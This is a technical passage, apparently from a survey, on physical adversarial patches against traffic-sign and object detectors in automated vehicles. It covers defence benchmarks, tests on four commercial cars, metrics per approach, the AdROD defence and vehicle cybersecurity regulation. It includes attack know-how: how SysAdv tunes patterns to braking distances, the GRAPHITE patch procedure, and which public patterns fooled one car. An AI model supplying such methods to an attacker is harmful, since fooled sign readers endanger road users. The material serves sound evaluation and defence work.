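| None | 63.06 | 61.04 | 89.34 | 83.77 |
| Median blurring | 89.86 | 75.00 | 94.80 | 83.56 |
| Random resizing and padding | 74.55 | 70.49 | 89.26 | 81.30 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 62.61 | 63.38 | 88.06 | 83.77 |
| Adversarial training on all four attacks | 96.70 | 95.19 | 97.64 | 88.96 |
| Contrastive learning | 53.83–66.26 | 52.11–59.16 | 81.67–97.15 | 79.31–100.00 |
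| Diffusion repair | 97.99 | 93.98 | 99.26 | 89.95 |

Diffusion and mixed adversarial training helped against every attack, but much less against stickers than against noise. No image-processing method improved recall on stickers. Training on stickers alone lowered recall below the undefended level, to 54.50% under random noise and 60.40% under FGSM.

For the distance task, the team replaced the sticker attack with CAP-Attack, which alters the image of the car ahead while the system runs. Unlike a printed patch, this attack requires access to the camera images. The next table gives the average error in metres. A positive error means the model overestimates the distance to the car ahead, which could lead the vehicle to follow too closely.

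| Defence | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | CAP-Attack, 0–20 m | CAP-Attack, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 29.62 | 6.83 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 25.55 | 1.98 |
| Random resizing and padding | 5.04 | 4.73 | −21.38 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.87 | 28.17 | 0.64 |
| Adversarial training on all four attacks | 5.84 | 4.89 | 0.79 |
| Diffusion repair | 4.98 | 8.42 | −4.08 |

Random resizing greatly reduced the error at short range but made distant cars seem more than 20 metres too close. Mixed adversarial training had a similar problem under random noise, where the average error at 60 to 80 metres went from 0.14 to −43.04 metres. Positive and negative errors cancel out, so the average can be small even when individual errors are large.

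The diffusion method is too slow to use in its present form. It took one to two seconds per image, while image processing took about 20 milliseconds and adversarial training added no time.

These figures probably overstate how well the defences work. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe reusing attacked images they had already generated, so the attacker did not adapt to the defence. The Auto-PGD results for stop signs are also suspicious, because Auto-PGD harmed the undefended detector less than FGSM or random noise did. That matches two of the five warning signs. The noise may have been stronger, or the attack may have been badly tuned. In either case, high recall under this attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

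### From digital overlays to a moving car

Testers can add a patch to stored images, render it in a simulator, print it and photograph it, or drive a car towards it. Each setting leaves something out:

| Setting | What testers can measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Digital overlay | The effect of thousands of patches on thousands of images | Printing, real light, camera effects |
| Simulation | The effect over a whole approach, including crashes | Real camera images and sensor timing |
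| Printed patch, camera at rest | Whether the pattern survives printing and a real camera | Motion blur and changes during an approach |
| Moving car on a test track | Detector, tracking, label memory and braking together | Most patches, places and weather conditions |

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, compared two of these settings without any attack. They tested an automated golf cart in a simulator, then on rollers in a laboratory with printed panels in front of it. Three problems appeared only in the laboratory. The cart often failed to detect vehicles, could not accelerate after a brake command until it had stopped completely, and missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot.

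Some errors also came from the laboratory setup. The detector often labelled a printed picture of a car "bed", perhaps because of the white space around it. Timing in the simulator varied from run to run, so the team could not repeat a test exactly. A developer comparing two versions of a defence in such a simulator could mistake the effect of a timing difference for an improvement.

#### Distance, size and placement

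In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) put printed patches on a stop sign in front of a small research car. The car's computer ran a small YOLOv5 detector, and the team had designed the patches on a larger version. They tested three natural-looking patches at three sizes, three positions on the sign and five distances from 0.30 to 0.90 metres. They also tested plain white and black squares to see how much of the effect came from covering the sign.

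The table shows how much each patch changed the detector's confidence in "stop", averaged over the three positions.

| Patch size and distance | Confidence without a patch | White square | Black square | Three adversarial patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.30 m | 0.78 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.13 to −0.22 |
| Large, 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| Large, 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
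| Large, 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

Small plain squares had no effect at close range, so nearly all of the effect of small adversarial patches there came from the printed pattern. With large patches, a plain square alone caused most of the drop, and at 0.60 metres the black square caused a larger drop than any adversarial patch. Without the plain squares for comparison, a reader might have attributed the whole drop to the attack.

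Averaging over three positions hides the result for the worst one, which an attacker would choose. The car and sign also stood still during each 15-second recording, and the team reported average confidence rather than how often the detector missed the sign. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which conditions matter than about how often a moving car would miss a stop sign.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them in 540 frames, at different distances, angles and light levels. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch, which is roughly how a driver approaches a sign. PAD, one of the best defences on digital images, did worse than many others on these frames because it often mistook people for patches. A developer therefore cannot assume that the best defence on digital images will also be best against printed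 patches.

### Patch benchmarks

A benchmark gives every team the same patches and images. APRICOT (2020) contains 1,011 photographs of 60 kinds of printed patch, so it includes real printing and camera effects. Its patches target general object detectors, not sign classifiers. REAP (2022) is closer to the stop-sign example because it contains photographs of more than 14,000 real traffic signs. It also has data on each sign's angle and lighting, so testers can add a digital patch that matches the scene. They can also design new patches for the defence they are testing, which they can't do with APRICOT because its patches are already in the photographs.

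Zheng and colleagues built a larger collection, with 94 kinds of patch on 94,000 images of people and everyday scenes. They found that locating patches accurately does not guarantee good protection. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against another defence, NutNet.

A benchmark average can also hide a weak point. With LGS, average precision for people averaged 71.58 out of 100 across all attacks and object detectors, but was 29.55 in the worst case. Without any defence, the average was 30.74.

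Developers can also train a defence on a benchmark's patches, which may help it against other patches. Retraining *Segment and Complete* on the new collection raised average precision from 4.17 to 71.29 against a kind of patch that was not in the training set. Retraining another defence, Adyolo, raised it only from 18.29 to 22.36 against the same patches.

### No failures in 300 trials

The 3/n rule for false alarms applies to any kind of failure. Suppose a defence fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

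(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials and no failures, the limit is 0.99%. One failure would raise it to about 1.6%.

In the stop-sign example, 300 frames from five approaches count as only five trials, because frames from the same approach are not independent. If the car reads the sign correctly on all five, the upper limit on the share of failed approaches is 45%, not the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

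Even 300 independent approaches only cover the mix of stickers and conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose one of 100 sticker designs always works and the other 99 never do. If the testers pick a design at random for each approach, they have about a 5% chance of never picking the harmful one in 300 approaches. The 1% limit is correct for a randomly chosen sticker, but an attacker who finds the harmful design succeeds every time.

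Real attackers search for such designs, as Morgulis and colleagues did when they screened theirs before printing any. Attackers can also choose the time of day, for example when low sun makes the sign hard to read.

Testers should therefore search for the most harmful sticker first and count failures afterwards. They can run an adaptive attack until it stops finding more harmful stickers, then test the most harmful one in 300 new approaches. The approaches have to be new because the testers chose the sticker for its results in the earlier ones. If there are no failures, the 1% limit applies to that sticker in those conditions. No number of approaches can rule out a more harmful sticker that the search missed.

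### Minimum contents of a test report

A test report for a patch defence should contain at least:

1. The model and the defence, with their exact versions and settings, and whether the result is for a classifier, an object detector or a whole vehicle.
2. The threat model, which the developer should fix before testing starts.
3. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy on the same images, with the number of images and any that the testers left out. Robust accuracy should count an image as correct only if no attack fooled the classifier on it.
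4. Every attack the testers tried, including those that failed, with the number of steps, starting patterns and queries. The report should also show whether a longer search still lowered accuracy.
5. The adaptive attack, including how it dealt with steps that have no useful gradient and how it tried to avoid the alarm, plus the results of checks for the five warning signs.
6. Results for plain patches of the same size, shape and position.
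7. The test setting, with separate results for each distance, patch size, position and light level, and the worst combination as well as the average.
8. The number of independent trials, what counted as a trial and as a failure, and the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate.
9. Access to the model, the code and the patches for an independent team, so that it can try stronger attacks. If the developer changes the defence afterwards, the testers need to design a new adaptive attack for the changed version.

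## From a misread sign to an unsafe manoeuvre

A wrong label in one frame need not change how the car drives, because later parts of the system determine which readings are used. Suppose the tracker in the stop-sign example starts following a sign after detecting it in four consecutive frames and drops it after missing it in six consecutive frames. Once the tracker is following the sign, a sticker could hide the sign in five of every six frames, an 83% success rate, without the tracker ever dropping it.

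A low error rate per frame is not necessarily safe either. If a sticker hid the sign in every fourth frame from the start, it would succeed in only 25% of frames, but the tracker would never get the four detections in a row that it needs, and the car would not stop. Real stickers do not work this regularly, but the example shows that the spacing of errors can matter more than their number.

A sticker that hides the sign in 40 of the 60 frames has a success rate of 67%, but its effect on the car depends on which 40 frames they are. At 50 km/h, the car has to start braking hard within 1.8 seconds of the sign becoming readable. If the sticker hides the sign in the first 40 frames, the car overruns the junction. If it hides the sign in the last 40, a car that remembers the sign has already started to brake.

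### Tests on four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested printed attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, which they labelled C1 to C4 and kept anonymous by agreement with the manufacturers. They used three published hiding attacks: a version of Eykholt's sticker method for object detectors and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They designed each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each type of sign.

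Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit as the car passed the sign.

| Car | Stop-sign patterns that worked | 25 mph patterns that worked | Remembers a sign for 60 seconds |
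|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | Does not read this sign | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Does not read this sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Does not read this sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two, Eykholt's method with Faster R-CNN and SIB with YOLOv5, succeeded in all three runs against C2's stop-sign function. C2 recognised the unaltered stop sign every time and read the 25 mph sign correctly in all 18 attacked runs.

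The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the three methods had averaged 51.6% in their original tests on other academic models. Those earlier results did not show which method would work on a car. FTE had the highest rate in those tests, 89.8%, but failed on all four cars, while Eykholt's method had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

Three runs are too few to estimate an attack's success rate precisely. By the zero-failure bound from the previous section, an attack that fails in all three independent runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, an attack that succeeds in all three could have a true rate as low as 37%. Pooling the 18 attacked runs on C1 lowers the upper limit to 15%, but that limit applies to the average over six patterns, and an attacker would use the most effective one.

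Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably not have changed the results, because each drive gave the car many chances to read the sign and no combination had mixed results. This is reasonable for the conditions they tested, but the runs for each combination took place on the same roof in similar light, so they are weak evidence about rain, dusk or another road. The team also notes that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed completely.

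The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four brands. Other models from the same brand may use different software, so "at least" is too strong.

### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why so many attacks failed, the team parked each car in front of an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, then drove past where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there in every run, even after 60 seconds. The team calls this spatial memorisation because the car discards the detected sign when it passes that place rather than after a fixed time.

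With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, because the car may store the sign after detecting it for a second. An appearing attack only has to work once, because the car then stores a sign that does not exist.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. C1 resisted all six stop-sign patterns without showing any such memory, possibly because the patterns did not fool its model. C2 had the memory but still missed the sign in six attacked drives. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor, and they could not check because they had no access to the cars' software.

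The four-car study also leaves out the attack that matters most for a sign classifier, changing one label into another. The effect of this attack would depend on how the car's memory of signs works. If the car keeps the first label it stores, the attacker has to fool it from far away. If a later label replaces an earlier one, a car that reads a speed-limit sign correctly at long range but misreads it just before passing will store the wrong limit. The study did not test which rule the cars use.

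### From success per frame to success per approach

Wang and colleagues propose two measures that take memory into account. Let d be the distance over which a model normally detects the sign, v the car's speed and t the time it needs to store a sign. The approach then contains m = d / (v·t) moments at which the car could store it. The tester divides the distance into n equal sections and measures the share of frames in which the attack works in each section i. If this share is fᵢ for a hiding attack and gᵢ for an appearing attack, the estimated success rates for a whole approach are

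SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n) and SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − gᵢ)^(m/n),

where ∏ means multiplying over all n sections. SysHA is the probability that the hiding attack works at every moment, and SysAA is the probability that the appearing attack works at least once. Both formulas assume that the moments are independent.

If a hiding attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, the probability that it works at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An appearing attack with only a 10% chance at each moment has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of working at least once, which is all it needs to succeed.

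| Success at each of ten moments | Hiding attack overall | Appearing attack overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |

The same arithmetic applies to defences. If a patch remover has only a 20% chance of restoring a hidden sign at each of the ten moments, the car still stores the sign on 89% of approaches. Against appearing attacks, a defence that blocks 99% of false signs at each moment still lets at least one through on about 10% of approaches. The same robust accuracy per frame could therefore be more than good enough against hiding attacks and far too low against appearing attacks.

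The team applied SysHA to hiding attacks on academic detectors, with full knowledge of each detector. It averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memory times of 0.05 to 1 second.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's method | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The appearing version of SIB worked in about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its estimated success rate per approach was 87.6%. A tester who measured only per-frame success would have considered the hiding attack the greater threat.

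#### Dependence between moments

As with certificates, the moments of an approach are probably not independent, because they share the same sticker and light. If a hiding attack works at all ten moments on 90% of approaches and at none on the rest, its success rate at each moment is still 90%, but it succeeds on 90% of approaches instead of the 35% expected under independence. If the successes of an appearing attack with a 10% rate at each moment clustered in the same way, it would succeed on only 10% of approaches.

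Dependence can also make the attack less likely to succeed over a whole approach. If the hiding attack always fails at exactly one of the ten moments, for example because the sticker is badly designed for one distance, it never succeeds overall. A success rate of 90% per moment is therefore compatible with anything from 0% to 90% per approach. None of the 30 combinations gave mixed results, which suggests strong dependence between drives, at least in the conditions of that test.

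#### Speed and late detection

The number of moments also depends on speed. If a car needs one second to store a sign it can detect from 50 metres, it has about 22 moments at 5 mph but only 4 or 5 at 25 mph. If a hiding attack has a 90% chance of success at each moment, and the moments are independent, it would succeed on about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 62% at 25 mph. The four cars had to be tested slowly for safety, but this may have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a street.

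SysHA can also overstate a car's safety, because it counts any detection before the car reaches the sign as a failed attack, even if the car can no longer stop in time. Eykholt's method was weakest between 5 and 10 metres, where it hid the sign in only 10% of frames. At 25 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop, so first detecting the sign in that range is too late. With a memory time of one second, the formula gives an attack success rate of 11% if all distances count, but 43% if only distances beyond 10 metres count.

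### Attacks designed for the whole driving system

Some of the same researchers had already studied the link between detection and braking. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with published hiding attacks, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres and measured how often four object detectors found the signs. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and a braking controller, and randomly removed detections to match the measured rates.

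None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the most effective one hid the sign in 71.2% of frames. The attacks worked best either far from the sign, where the undefended detectors often missed an ordinary sign too, or very close to it, after the decision to brake. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the detector under the SIB attack still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was following it in time for the car to stop.

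The team then developed SysAdv, a way of designing patterns around the moment when the car has to brake. It makes two changes to expectation over transformation:

1. It uses realistic sign sizes. A sign's width in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance. For a car at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a width close to s is therefore proportional to 1/s², so a width of 40 pixels occurs about four times as often as one of 80. Earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common.
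2. It uses only the distances that affect braking. These run from the shortest distance in which the car can stop to the longest distance at which the detector normally finds the sign.

The next table shows how often the simulated car crossed the stop line in ten runs. It leaves out speeds at which the car did not always stop for an unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | With SysAdv |
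|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's method, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Together, the two changes raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. Realistic sizes alone gave an average of about 20%, and the restricted distances alone gave about 28%. The 10% result at 25 mph also needed an extra term that favours smooth patterns.

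The zero violation rates for the original attacks depend heavily on the simulated car's settings. When the team reduced braking from 6 to 3.4 m/s², the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs at 35 mph with the tracker settings of Baidu Apollo, an automated driving system. The imaginary tracker above has the same settings, with four detections to start tracking and six misses to stop. With the settings of Autoware.AI, another such system, the rate was 50%. A car that brakes more gently has to recognise the sign earlier, so an attack that works only at long range becomes dangerous.

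The simulation may also have made the attacks look weaker because it removed each detection independently. Under that assumption, if an attack hides the sign in 60% of frames, the detector misses it in all of six given consecutive frames only about 5% of the time. On a real road, misses tend to cluster, which makes a tracker more likely to lose the sign. The sample was also small, since seeing no violations in ten independent runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 26%.

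Older attacks could be harmful against other targets. A patterned T-shirt designed to hide pedestrians caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs before the team changed it, and 82% afterwards. All of these attacks used full knowledge of an object detector. The team did not test them on a real car and says their effect there remains unclear.

### AdROD's changing detectors

SysAdv gives developers a harder test for their defences. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used it to test an object detector that changes from frame to frame. The changes are meant to stop an attacker from designing a sticker for the exact model that will process it.

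AdROD starts with an ordinary YOLO detector. For each new version, a second network, a hypernetwork, turns random numbers into small changes to the detector's weights. The same numbers determine how the program shuffles pixels within 4 × 4 blocks, and each version learns to detect objects in images shuffled its own way. A sticker that fools one version may therefore look quite different once shuffled for the next. Training uses only clean images, so the defence does not depend on examples of known patches.

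If Θ is a table of weights in the original detector, the new table is Θ + BA, where A and B are much smaller tables, so the hypernetwork does not produce complete sets of weights. This reduces the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million, small enough for a vehicle computer.

Both kinds of variation are necessary. SysAdv fooled the original detector in 72.8% of cases on digitally altered images of stop signs. Changing only the weights reduced this to 61.3%, shuffling only the pixels to 49.8%, and doing both to 19.5%.

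#### Continuous and on-demand protection

In continuous mode, AdROD runs ten versions on every frame. It keeps uncertain detections on which the versions disagree strongly, because a sticker tends to hide an object from some versions but not others. Running ten versions cut the speed on a Jetson AGX Xavier from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second.

The on-demand mode avoids most of this slowdown by waiting for a suspicious event. A tracker predicts where each object should appear in the next frame. As the car approaches a sign, the sign should grow and then leave the picture at its edge, so a sign that suddenly vanishes is suspicious. If the detector misses a sign for three frames in a row, AdROD runs new versions one at a time until one of them finds the sign again near the predicted position. This mode runs at almost normal speed when there is no attack and averages 13.9 frames a second during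 one.

The three-frame limit is a compromise. With a limit of one frame, slightly fewer attacks succeeded, but the detector's ordinary misses triggered the defence almost every time. With five, the response was slower and more attacks succeeded.

The team put a printed SysAdv patch on a real stop sign and approached it from 20 metres. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector beyond 12 metres, but hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole approach, the attack success rate was 2.5% with continuous protection and 5.8% with on-demand protection.

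AdROD did less well on recordings from a separate vehicle that drove past patched signs at 20 km/h with a wide-angle camera. Two patches fooled the undefended detector in 75.9% and 71.9% of cases. Continuous protection lowered these rates to 31.0% and 21.9%, and on-demand protection lowered both to about 34%. The wide-angle camera made the signs smaller in the image, which may have made them harder to recover. A developer should therefore not rely on the 2.5% figure for a different camera.

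#### Stopping at the line

The team also simulated a car that has to stop at a line in front of a patched stop sign. The car approaches at 20 to 40 km/h and updates its perception 20 times a second. It starts to brake once it has detected the sign in at least three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive.

The undefended car did worse as its speed rose. With either mode of AdROD, the car never missed the sign at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it still made every stop with continuous protection, but it occasionally missed one with on-demand protection because it had fewer frames in which to start tracking the sign and then notice that it had vanished.

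The Jetson processed only 5.4 frames a second with ten versions, far below the simulated 20 updates a second, so the team repeated the simulation at lower rates. Continuous protection still missed no stops at 40 km/h, but on-demand protection missed more signs and stopped over the line more often at 5 to 10 updates a second. The stop-sign example is harder than either simulation. At 50 km/h, the car has 0.7 seconds before it must start gentle braking. At 5.4 frames a second, that is time for three complete updates, and the car would need to detect the sign in all three.

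#### Attackers who know AdROD

Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything except the random numbers. These attackers' most successful pattern fooled continuous protection in 25.7% of images, compared with 19.5% for a pattern designed only against the ordinary detector. However, the patterns they designed against ten generated versions at once succeeded in only 15.3% to 18.4% of images. Attackers can always ignore extra knowledge, so having it should not make them less successful. The search therefore probably missed the strongest pattern, and the 25.7% may be too low.

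A more basic weakness of the on-demand mode, which the team acknowledges, is that it can detect that a sign has vanished only if the tracker was already following it. If a sticker works from the moment the sign comes into view, and keeps working, the defence never starts. The team suggests also running the extra versions at regular intervals. Neither mode deals with appearing attacks, and all of these results are for object detectors, not sign classifiers.

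### Traces of a whole drive

When a simulated car misses a stop, the developer needs to see how the error arose over time, which the detector's average confidence doesn't show. Confidence of 0.7 throughout an approach gives the same average as 0.9 for 45 frames and 0.1 for 15, but in the second case the car might lose the sign just when it has to brake.

Sharma, Narayan and colleagues (2024), in *AVATAR*, record this kind of change as a trace, a series of measurements over time. They put a patch on a board mounted on a vehicle in the CARLA simulator, drive a second car through the same streets and measure how confidently a YOLOv5 detector recognises the patched vehicle. A program called the Adversarial Trace Classifier then uses the trace to estimate whether a patch was present.

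The *AVATAR* project page describes 100 traces, 40 from ordinary drives and 60 with a patch. Confidence stayed above 85% in varied weather and light without a patch, but dropped sharply and varied much more with one, especially at noon in clear weather. The effect was weaker in rain, in dust storms and at night, so a patch test done only in bad weather could make a detector look more robust than it is.

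The ordinary traces formed a tight cluster and the patched ones were more spread out. This suggests that traces can help developers find attacked drives among thousands of simulations, but the project page gives no error rate for the trace classifier. The classifier runs after the simulation has finished, so it does not warn a moving car.

According to the *Experimental Workflow for AVATAR*, CARLA's autopilot drives the car while the program records the detector's confidence. A drop in confidence is therefore not evidence that the car would have braked too late. To show late braking, a developer would need to let the detector's output control the car, and also record the tracked position, the remembered label, the speed and the braking command.

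### The dispute over practical relevance

Researchers disagree about how much published attacks matter for real cars. Wang and colleagues conclude from the four-car tests and their SysHA estimates that existing hiding attacks are unlikely to affect commercial sign readers in general. The simulations of the original attacks also suggest this. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Fung and colleagues, late 2025) still described it as unclear whether such attacks lead to harmful driving across different systems and situations.

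A successful attack may also do little harm. The team judged success on the four cars by the sign shown on the display and did not measure braking. A driver watching the road can still see a stop sign with a sticker on it. The signs stood on a car park roof, so no map could have contained them, but on a public road a map might supply the missing sign.

On the opposing view, an attacker needs only one pattern that works. As Metzen and Yatsura argued for certified defences, the same pattern could work on every car with the same software. Both patterns that fooled C2 came from public detectors, and the attackers needed no access to its software. Someone who rented a C2 and tried the same six stop-sign patterns would find the two that work within an afternoon. In a driverless car, nobody would be watching for the missed sign.

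The 6.67% figure helps estimate what happens when a randomly chosen car encounters a randomly chosen published pattern. It is the wrong figure for a safety argument about one model, because an attacker can choose both the car and the pattern. For C2's stop-sign function, the relevant result is that the attack succeeded in all three runs, which is enough to refute a claim that the function resists printed stickers.

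The failed attacks on the other cars support a much weaker conclusion. The four-car study used older attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar academic models, so it did not include SysAdv. SysAdv shows that attackers can make a pattern much more effective by accounting for braking, but only when they know the detector. Nobody has shown that its patterns transfer to a commercial car. The maker of C1 can report that six older patterns failed in 18 slow drives in sunshine. To claim more, it would need to test at normal speeds, with new patterns designed for its own car, and count the approaches on which the car failed to stop.

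## What standards and vehicle law ask for

A manufacturer that has tested its sign reader with stickers eventually has to show the results to an assessor or an approval authority. Seven documents shape what assessors and authorities expect. Six are voluntary standards or technical reports, mostly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The seventh, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), is binding in the countries that apply it. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules. Loba and colleagues advise developers to argue separately that they follow standards and that they obey the law, although a law can make a voluntary standard compulsory.

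| Document | Subject | Evidence it requests | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | Hazard analysis, a risk level for each hazard, tests | No AI guidance |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a fault | Analysis and tests of conditions that trigger errors | No AI guidance |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering | Threat analysis, risk ratings, tests of countermeasures | No AI guidance |
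| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity approval | Risk assessment, countermeasures, tests, monitoring | Not named |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | A reasoned safety argument as well as the evidence itself | – |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | A safety case that meets the standard's criteria | No AI guidance |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | None required; it describes assessment methods | – |

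The four "no AI guidance" entries come from *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, a 2023 overview by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues from the car-parts supplier ZF, the German Federal Office for Information Security and a testing company. That label may be too sweeping for UL 4600, which covers autonomous products. A dash marks a point that neither this overview nor the study by Loba and colleagues settles, so a developer has to check the standard itself.

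None of the seven documents sets a minimum robust or certified accuracy. At its highest risk level, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. This target covers a broken memory chip, but not a wrong label from a classifier whose hardware and software work as designed.

### A deliberate attack between safety and security

When a sticker makes the classifier label a stop sign "speed limit", nothing in the car is broken, so a fault analysis under ISO 26262 may not find the problem. ISO 21448 seems to fit better, because it covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. A sticker can have the same effect as glare, but someone puts it there on purpose, and ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity.

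Cybersecurity engineers usually look for ways into the vehicle's electronics, but an attacker can use a sticker to fool the image classifier without touching the car. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) reports that many AI engineers regard adversarial examples as more of a performance issue than a security problem. Each team can therefore reasonably believe that the other is handling these attacks.

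The two disciplines also measure risk differently. ISO 26262 assigns each hazard a level from A to D, based on how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well people can control the outcome. Frequency can be estimated for worn parts and bad weather because neither adapts to the car's design.

Attackers adapt, so the rate of attacks can change quickly. Suppose one stop sign in a million carries a sticker that fools the classifier, and a car passes 20 stop signs a day (illustrative figures). The car would meet one about once in 137 years, and a fleet of 100,000 cars would meet two a day. These rates could rise a thousandfold within a week of someone publishing a working sticker design.

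Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how feasible an attack is. One of the standard's methods uses five factors: the time the attacker needs, their expertise, their knowledge of the target, their opportunity to reach it and their equipment. Engineers then combine the rating with the severity of the possible harm to determine the level of risk.

Rating an attack's feasibility avoids guessing how many attackers there are, but the rating is not a probability. An easy attack that nobody wants to carry out still gets a high rating. Engineers can't multiply "high feasibility" by a classifier's error rate to get crashes per hour, so they can't add sticker attacks to a list of hardware failure rates and compare the total with a safety target.

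### The duties in UN Regulation 155

UNECE's regulation requires a manufacturer to assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect the vehicle against them and test the protection before approval. The manufacturer must then watch for new attacks and report at least once a year on whether its countermeasures still work. The approval authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not assessed the risks or has not tested enough.

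An annex lists threats that every assessment must cover, such as forged messages and corrupted software updates. It doesn't mention machine learning or altered road signs. The closest entry is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A manufacturer could classify a sticker attack under this entry, since the sticker changes what the camera records. But the countermeasure listed for this group of threats is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which wouldn't stop a sticker attack because the attacker needs no access to the car.

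The manufacturer must still assess risks that the list omits, because the assessment has to include "any other relevant risk". If a listed countermeasure is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must find one that works. Sticker attacks have been published for nearly a decade, so it would be hard to argue that the risk is irrelevant to a car that acts on road signs. For falsified driving data, the annex also suggests comparing several sources of information. A car that checks the camera's label against a map applies the same idea.

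The regulation sets no numerical pass mark for any of this. Each authority adopts its own minimum performance levels and uploads them to a secure database before it grants its first approval, so that other authorities can comment. Two authorities could therefore start with different expectations about adversarial stickers. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434.

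The risk rating also affects how much outside testing the defence gets. The authority or its technical service tests a sample of the security measures, concentrating on risks that the manufacturer rated high in its assessment. If the manufacturer rates a sticker attack as barely feasible, the official tests may not include one.

### An attempt to reproduce GRAPHITE

In 2023, two researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, examined how feasible such an attack really was. Hamon and Junklewitz, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published method for designing patches against sign classifiers. They chose its white-box version, which works as follows:

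1. The program starts with a mask that typically covers the whole image.
2. It designs a pattern inside the mask that should produce a chosen wrong label under 100 random changes of viewpoint and light.
3. If the pattern works under at least 80% of these changes, the program removes the parts of the mask that influence the label least and designs a new pattern for the smaller area.
4. It repeats this until the attack fails, then returns the last pattern that worked.

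The published description left out several settings, and the researchers had to fix problems in the public code. They then wrote their own version and ran it on two professional graphics cards. On ten types of German sign, their patches worked under 75.37% of the random changes, close to the 77.53% they got with the original code. With a different set of random changes, the figure fell to 54.97%, which suggests that the method had adapted to the changes in its default settings.

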